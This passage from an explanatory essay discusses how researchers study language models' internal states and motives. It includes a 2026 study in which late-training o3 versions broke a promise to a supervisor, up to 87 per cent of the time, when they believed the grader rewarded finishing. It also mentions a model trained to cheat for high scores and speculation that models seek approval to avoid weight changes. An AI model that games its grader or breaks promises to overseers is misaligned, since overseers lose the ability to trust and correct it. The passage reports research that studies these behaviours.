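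This time the probe passed two checks on the chosen path, identifying its first state with 88.6 per cent accuracy and how it continued with 75.6 per cent. For the unchosen path it was right 52.1 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. This failure is more informative than the original one because the two checks showed that the probe could read similar information.

Sion still had reasons for caution. The experiment was exploratory, and the planned follow-up would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed. Accuracy also rose to 70.3 per cent when the rules that differed between the worlds came earlier in the prompt. The failure therefore applies to one type of probe, one model and one arrangement of the text.

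Even a successful probe would have been direct evidence only that the model contained information about a possible future. Sion distinguishes this from constructing the information by working through the path and from using it to guide the choice.

### Whether a model is trying to please its grader

Companies train many language models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader, often automated, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The resulting model might be motivated to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. These motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

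In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the motives by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

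In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each percentage is based on about 300 trials.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the model follows the grader | More often | Less often |
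| Prediction if the model follows the leaders | Less often | More often |
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version did the opposite of what a model that followed the leaders would do. The early version also leaned towards the grader, but by 16 percentage points instead of 78. The difference between the two copies is more informative than either percentage alone. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

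The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), says the researchers did not describe the grader's preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test and act accordingly. The documents they used instead had to describe two authorities. In an early experiment, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders, then gave it documents that said European law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leaders would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. With only one authority in the documents, the test could not distinguish a desire to please OpenAI's leaders from a desire to please the European Union.

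Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders, and the method identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks. They also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat in order to score well. On average, it shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred coding style, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. Sion's original probe had not passed any comparable check.

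One rival explanation for the o3 results is that later versions pay more attention to the documents' content in general. This would not explain why, across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training while preferences among users, leaders and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. A narrower version is harder to rule out, in which a model late in training has a clearer idea of what a grader is and so absorbs documents about graders better. The researchers also acknowledge that the documents may differ in some unnoticed way that favours one authority.

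The late version may also have been trying to serve OpenAI after all. The company built the grader, so a model might treat the grader's scores as better evidence of what the company wants than its leaders' statements. Researchers could test this by adding documents in which the company describes the grader as faulty. A model trying to serve the company should then stop following the grader.

The results also do not show why a model would want the grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. The researchers deliberately defined reward-seeking to cover both motives. The two might lead to different behaviour if the model believed that the grader's scores no longer had any consequences, since a model protecting another goal would then have no reason to keep pleasing the grader.

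The late version's written reasoning often mentioned what the grader wanted. This supports the researchers' interpretation, but Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a reason not to rely on what the model wrote. The change in behaviour is better evidence because it would count against the leaders' influence even if the model had written nothing about its reasons.

### Whether to rely on behaviour or look inside

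*Beyond Behavior* (2026) holds that behavioural evaluation cannot support claims about intelligence. Friedman and Duede (2026) think that methods for studying a model's internal activity are too fragile, and that researchers must rely on a model's behaviour when attributing beliefs to it.

The best argument for distrusting behaviour is that, in cases like Block's lookup table and the Clock and Pizza networks, a test score does not show how a system reached its answers. If intelligence depends on how the system reached them, the score omits the most important information.

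All three examples give this argument some support. Claude's correct sum and its plausible explanation both suggested a method it apparently does not use. The small Qwen model's answers did not reveal that it contained information about validity. A version of o3 that keeps its promises only because it expects a reward for honesty could do as well on an ordinary honesty test as a model that is actually honest.

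But these are limits of particular tests, and more informative ones are possible. For instance, Claude's errors could be evidence about how it adds. Someone who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, and only when there is something to carry. A poor estimate on Claude's approximate path could make the answer ten too high or ten too low, whether or not there was anything to carry. The o3 experiment shows even more clearly that behaviour can be evidence about motives. Although it changed the models' weights, which an ordinary evaluation does not do, it distinguished between two motives by observing what the models did, without examining their internal activity.

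The case for relying on behaviour starts from the idea that beliefs affect what people do. If someone believes a bridge is unsafe, we expect them to avoid it, warn others and perhaps call an engineer. A pattern of activity without such effects would not obviously be a belief, however accurately a probe could read it. On this view, the Qwen model did not believe that any of the conclusions were invalid while it was answering YES to everything. That seems a reasonable use of "belief", but the information was still present in the model's activity, and it helps to explain why four examples were enough to improve the answers so much.

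The complaint about fragility is well founded. Sion's first probe missed states whose names were in the prompt, and Méloux and colleagues found thousands of acceptable explanations for a network that computes XOR. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, ten superficial features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted whether a conclusion was right at least as well as probes did. For the model with 4 billion weights, the text features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe had an AUC of 0.818.

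However, behaviour can be just as fragile. Villuri and colleagues found that rewording a question could switch the same model from always answering YES to always answering NO. If sensitivity to such details disqualified a method, it would disqualify most behavioural tests of language models too.

Friedman and Duede's view is about beliefs, so it does not directly apply to how Claude adds. It might apply to Claude's explanation of its method, which we could take as expressing a belief. Behaviour may be enough to justify attributing that belief to Claude, but the evidence that the belief is false came from tracing Claude's internal activity and intervening on it.
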